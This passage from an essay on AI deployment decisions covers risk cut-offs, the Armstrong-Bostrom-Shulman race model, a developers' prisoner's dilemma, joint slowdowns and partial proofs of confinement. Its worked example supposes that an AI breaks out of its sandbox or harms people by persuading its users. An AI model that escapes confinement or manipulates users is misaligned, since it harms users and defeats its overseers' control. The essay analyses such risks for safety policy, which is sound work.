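For γ of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption would not justify a risk of more than about 7 percent, because consumption can provide only a limited amount of wellbeing. Longer lives make a much larger difference because they offset the risk of death directly.

On the growth-only figures for γ = 3, the developer in the example should not deploy even with a proof, because the remaining 2 percent risk is slightly above the cut-off. If AI also halves the death rate, even the tested system's 10 percent risk is well below the cut-off. But these cut-offs show only whether using AI is better than never using it. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until further work can no longer reduce the risk, and only then apply the cut-off.

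Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the possibility that pausing makes AI safer. An August 2025 update reported an error in the code behind the table of optimal pauses. The code had searched for the best option only among nearby alternatives, and after the correction a pause is optimal in some cases. Policy conclusions from such models can depend on details that few readers would check.

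Jones and Bostrom both treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person's risk is the same. As Jones points out, many people think extinction is worse than that, and they would set lower cut-offs for acceptable risk.

### Why more rivals and more information can raise the risk

The models described so far have a single decision-maker. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winning team's AI succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures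 the enmity between them.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's, and all choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and then it has only added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level is µ/(en). Doubling the number of teams halves the safety level each one chooses, because a team that is less likely to win expects to lose less by lowering its safety, while its chance of winning rises by as much as before.

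Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for three levels of information. With µ = 2, they produce the following risks of disaster:

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information raises the risk because teams learn when cutting corners would help them win. A team that learns it is weak has to take risks to have any chance, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to do the same to stay ahead. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Extra teams can also make the race safer if teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is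 less likely to win against many others.

AI companies publish benchmark scores and follow each other's releases, so they are closest to the last column. Real companies also learn and react over several years, whereas each team in the model chooses once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust, and favouring lines of research in which taking risks gives little advantage. Quick proofs would help with the last of these, because a company gains very little by skipping a proof that takes a week instead of five years.

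In a race, a developer can also use safety techniques to go faster or take on more dangerous projects. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, but that accepting even higher risks would be rational for selfish developers. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the danger. For example, suppose a reckless company will deploy at any risk below 30 percent. If its system has a risk of 40 percent, it holds back, and a careful rival has time to deploy a proven system with a risk of 2 percent. If a published technique halves the reckless company's risk to 20 percent, the company deploys first, and the world faces a risk of 20 percent instead of 2 percent.

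### When a developer's best choice is not the world's

Two identical developers, A and B, can each go ahead at 10 percent risk or wait for a proof that reduces the risk to 2 percent, with a 1 percent loss from delay. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of deploying first. If only one goes ahead, it deploys first. Each developer values the other's success half as much as its own.

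| Choices | A's score | B's score | The world's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| A goes ahead, B waits | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Both go ahead | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

A and B each score higher by going ahead, whatever the other does. Both therefore go ahead, although each would score higher if they both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a little rivalry is enough to produce it here. When both are waiting, either one gains by going ahead if it values the other's success at less than about 86 percent of its own.

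An agreement to wait could change each developer's choice if each could detect the other's cheating. Suppose a developer caught preparing to go ahead loses its advantage because the other then goes ahead too. With the scores in the table, cheating has a lower expected score than keeping the agreement once the chance of being caught exceeds about 77 percent. If each developer valued the other's success at three quarters of its own, that threshold would fall to 45 percent, so trust and inspection can partly substitute for each other.

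### The inputs that matter most

The table starts from the case of the single developer with a rival, where waiting scores about 0.03 less than going ahead. It then varies one input at a time over invented but fairly wide ranges.

| Input | Range | Waiting's advantage over going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| r, risk of the tested system | 2% to 30% | −0.11 to +0.17 |
| k, risk of the rival's system | 5% to 40% | +0.06 to −0.15 |
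| q, chance that the rival is first | 10% to 90% | +0.05 to −0.08 |
| d, delay cost | 0% to 10% | −0.03 to −0.07 |
| s, risk after a proof | 0% to 10% | −0.02 to −0.06 |

Only the first three can reverse the decision. Waiting becomes better if r is above about 13 percent, k is below about 15 percent, or q is below about 41 percent. The quality of the proof matters least because, in this example, the developer has only a 40 percent chance of using it.

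The risk of the tested system is also one of the hardest inputs to measure, because frontier models are hard to test. Even supporters of proofs should therefore want better tests, which would help show whether waiting is justified. The risk of the rival's system is even harder to estimate, and a developer has a motive to exaggerate it.

The range for the loss from delay is narrow for anyone who counts only existing people. On Bostrom's 2026 figures, the loss is already nearly 10 percent for a four-year wait and about 46 percent for a 25-year wait. For someone who adopts his 2003 view, the loss from either wait is close to zero. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to wait.

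### Refusing to deploy without a proof

A rule against deployment without proof does best in these models when the tested system is very risky, there are few rivals, and future generations are given a lot of weight. It works badly if only one developer adopts it, because that developer drops out while the others continue. The rule may amount to a ban on general chatbots, since nobody can write the specification for one. Bostrom doubts that regulators could define sensible safety standards precisely enough to make deployment depend on them.

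By the 2003 argument, a ban lasting decades does almost no harm if it eventually ends, but a civilisation that never developed the technology would lose nearly everything of value. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause might become permanent. In the example, if the chance of that is more than about 8.2 percent, it outweighs the benefit of the proof, even for someone who does not mind the delay.

### Deploying tested systems to keep the lead

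A careful developer can argue that if it waits, a more reckless one will deploy first. The model supports deploying early on these grounds when the rival is likely to be first and much more dangerous, provided that deploying first prevents the rival's disaster. But the rival can use the same argument. If each company believes it is the careful one, both deploy early, and their reasoning creates the race they used to justify it.

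Defenders of this policy can answer that a lead gives a company time to work on safety. Bostrom favours having the front-runner use some or all of its lead to pause for extra precautions once AGI becomes possible. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He concedes, though, that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. A few months might be enough for more tests, or for a proof about a small kernel, but not for a proof that an AI's actions are safe in the physical world.

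### Slowing down together

A joint slowdown addresses the prisoner's dilemma, since the two developers' combined score is highest when both wait. The main danger is that some parties cheat or never join. Bostrom lists several ways a slowdown could leave the world worse off. Work could move to secret programmes or to the least cooperative countries, or an exemption for national security could shift it to the military. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI makes a dangerous jump when the pause ends. Enforcement strong enough to prevent all this might also become a tool of oppression.

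A narrower agreement would avoid some of these problems. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were equally advanced in AI when dangerous systems were close, both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that their biggest AI centres were idle. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the Oxford philosopher's views, reports that he considers a US–China agreement not to build superintelligence more plausible than most people assume. If progress is gradual, leaders will be able to see the danger in existing systems instead of having to imagine it. But he thinks a sudden speed-up would let the leading company pull far ahead and intensify the race. An agreement is therefore easier to reach if progress is gradual than if AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

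### Proving the parts that can be contained and testing the rest

A developer can also seek proofs only for the parts it can specify, such as the software that confines an AI, and rely on tests for everything else. This is less safe than a full proof but takes much less time. Suppose that of the tested system's 10 percent risk, 6 points come from the chance that it breaks out of its confinement and 4 from harm it could do through permitted channels, such as persuading its users. Suppose also that a proof about the confinement takes six months, compared with five years for a full proof, and cuts the 6 points to 1. The total risk would then be 5 percent.

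Suppose also that the rival is equally likely to deploy in any month and has a 60 percent chance of doing so within five years. Its chance of being first in the first six months is then only about 9 percent. If the delay cost also shrinks in proportion, the scores are:

| Policy | No rival | With the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead on tests alone | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Prove the confinement and test the rest | 0.95 | 0.94 |
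| Wait for a full proof | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The full proof is best for a developer with no rivals, but the partial proof is best when there is a race. Under these assumptions, waiting six months for the partial proof is better than going ahead as long as the proof cuts the total risk from 10 percent to below about 9 percent.

Tests can also reduce the risk that remains after a proof by checking the proof's assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests that detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found in the trusted bases of verified systems. If tests found the same share of the faults behind a proof's remaining 2 percent risk, and engineers fixed them, the risk would fall to about 0.4 percent. This estimate is optimistic because the researchers already knew about the bugs when they wrote the tests, and mistakes in a model of human behaviour would be much harder to find.

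Critics of the combination can object that the proof covers the wrong danger. If 9 of the 10 points of risk came from permitted channels, a perfect proof of confinement would remove only 1 point, which would barely justify the wait. The share of risk from permitted channels is also likely to grow as companies give their agents more permissions. And a company might advertise its system as "proven" when it has proved only that the system can't escape its sandbox.

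A developer can address the last two points to some extent by stating which risks the proof covers, as a safety case requires, and by keeping the system's permissions narrow enough for the proof to matter. It would withhold any permission whose risks neither a proof nor a convincing test could address. But that would make the system less useful than a rival's, so the developer's caution would again put it at a disadvantage in the race.
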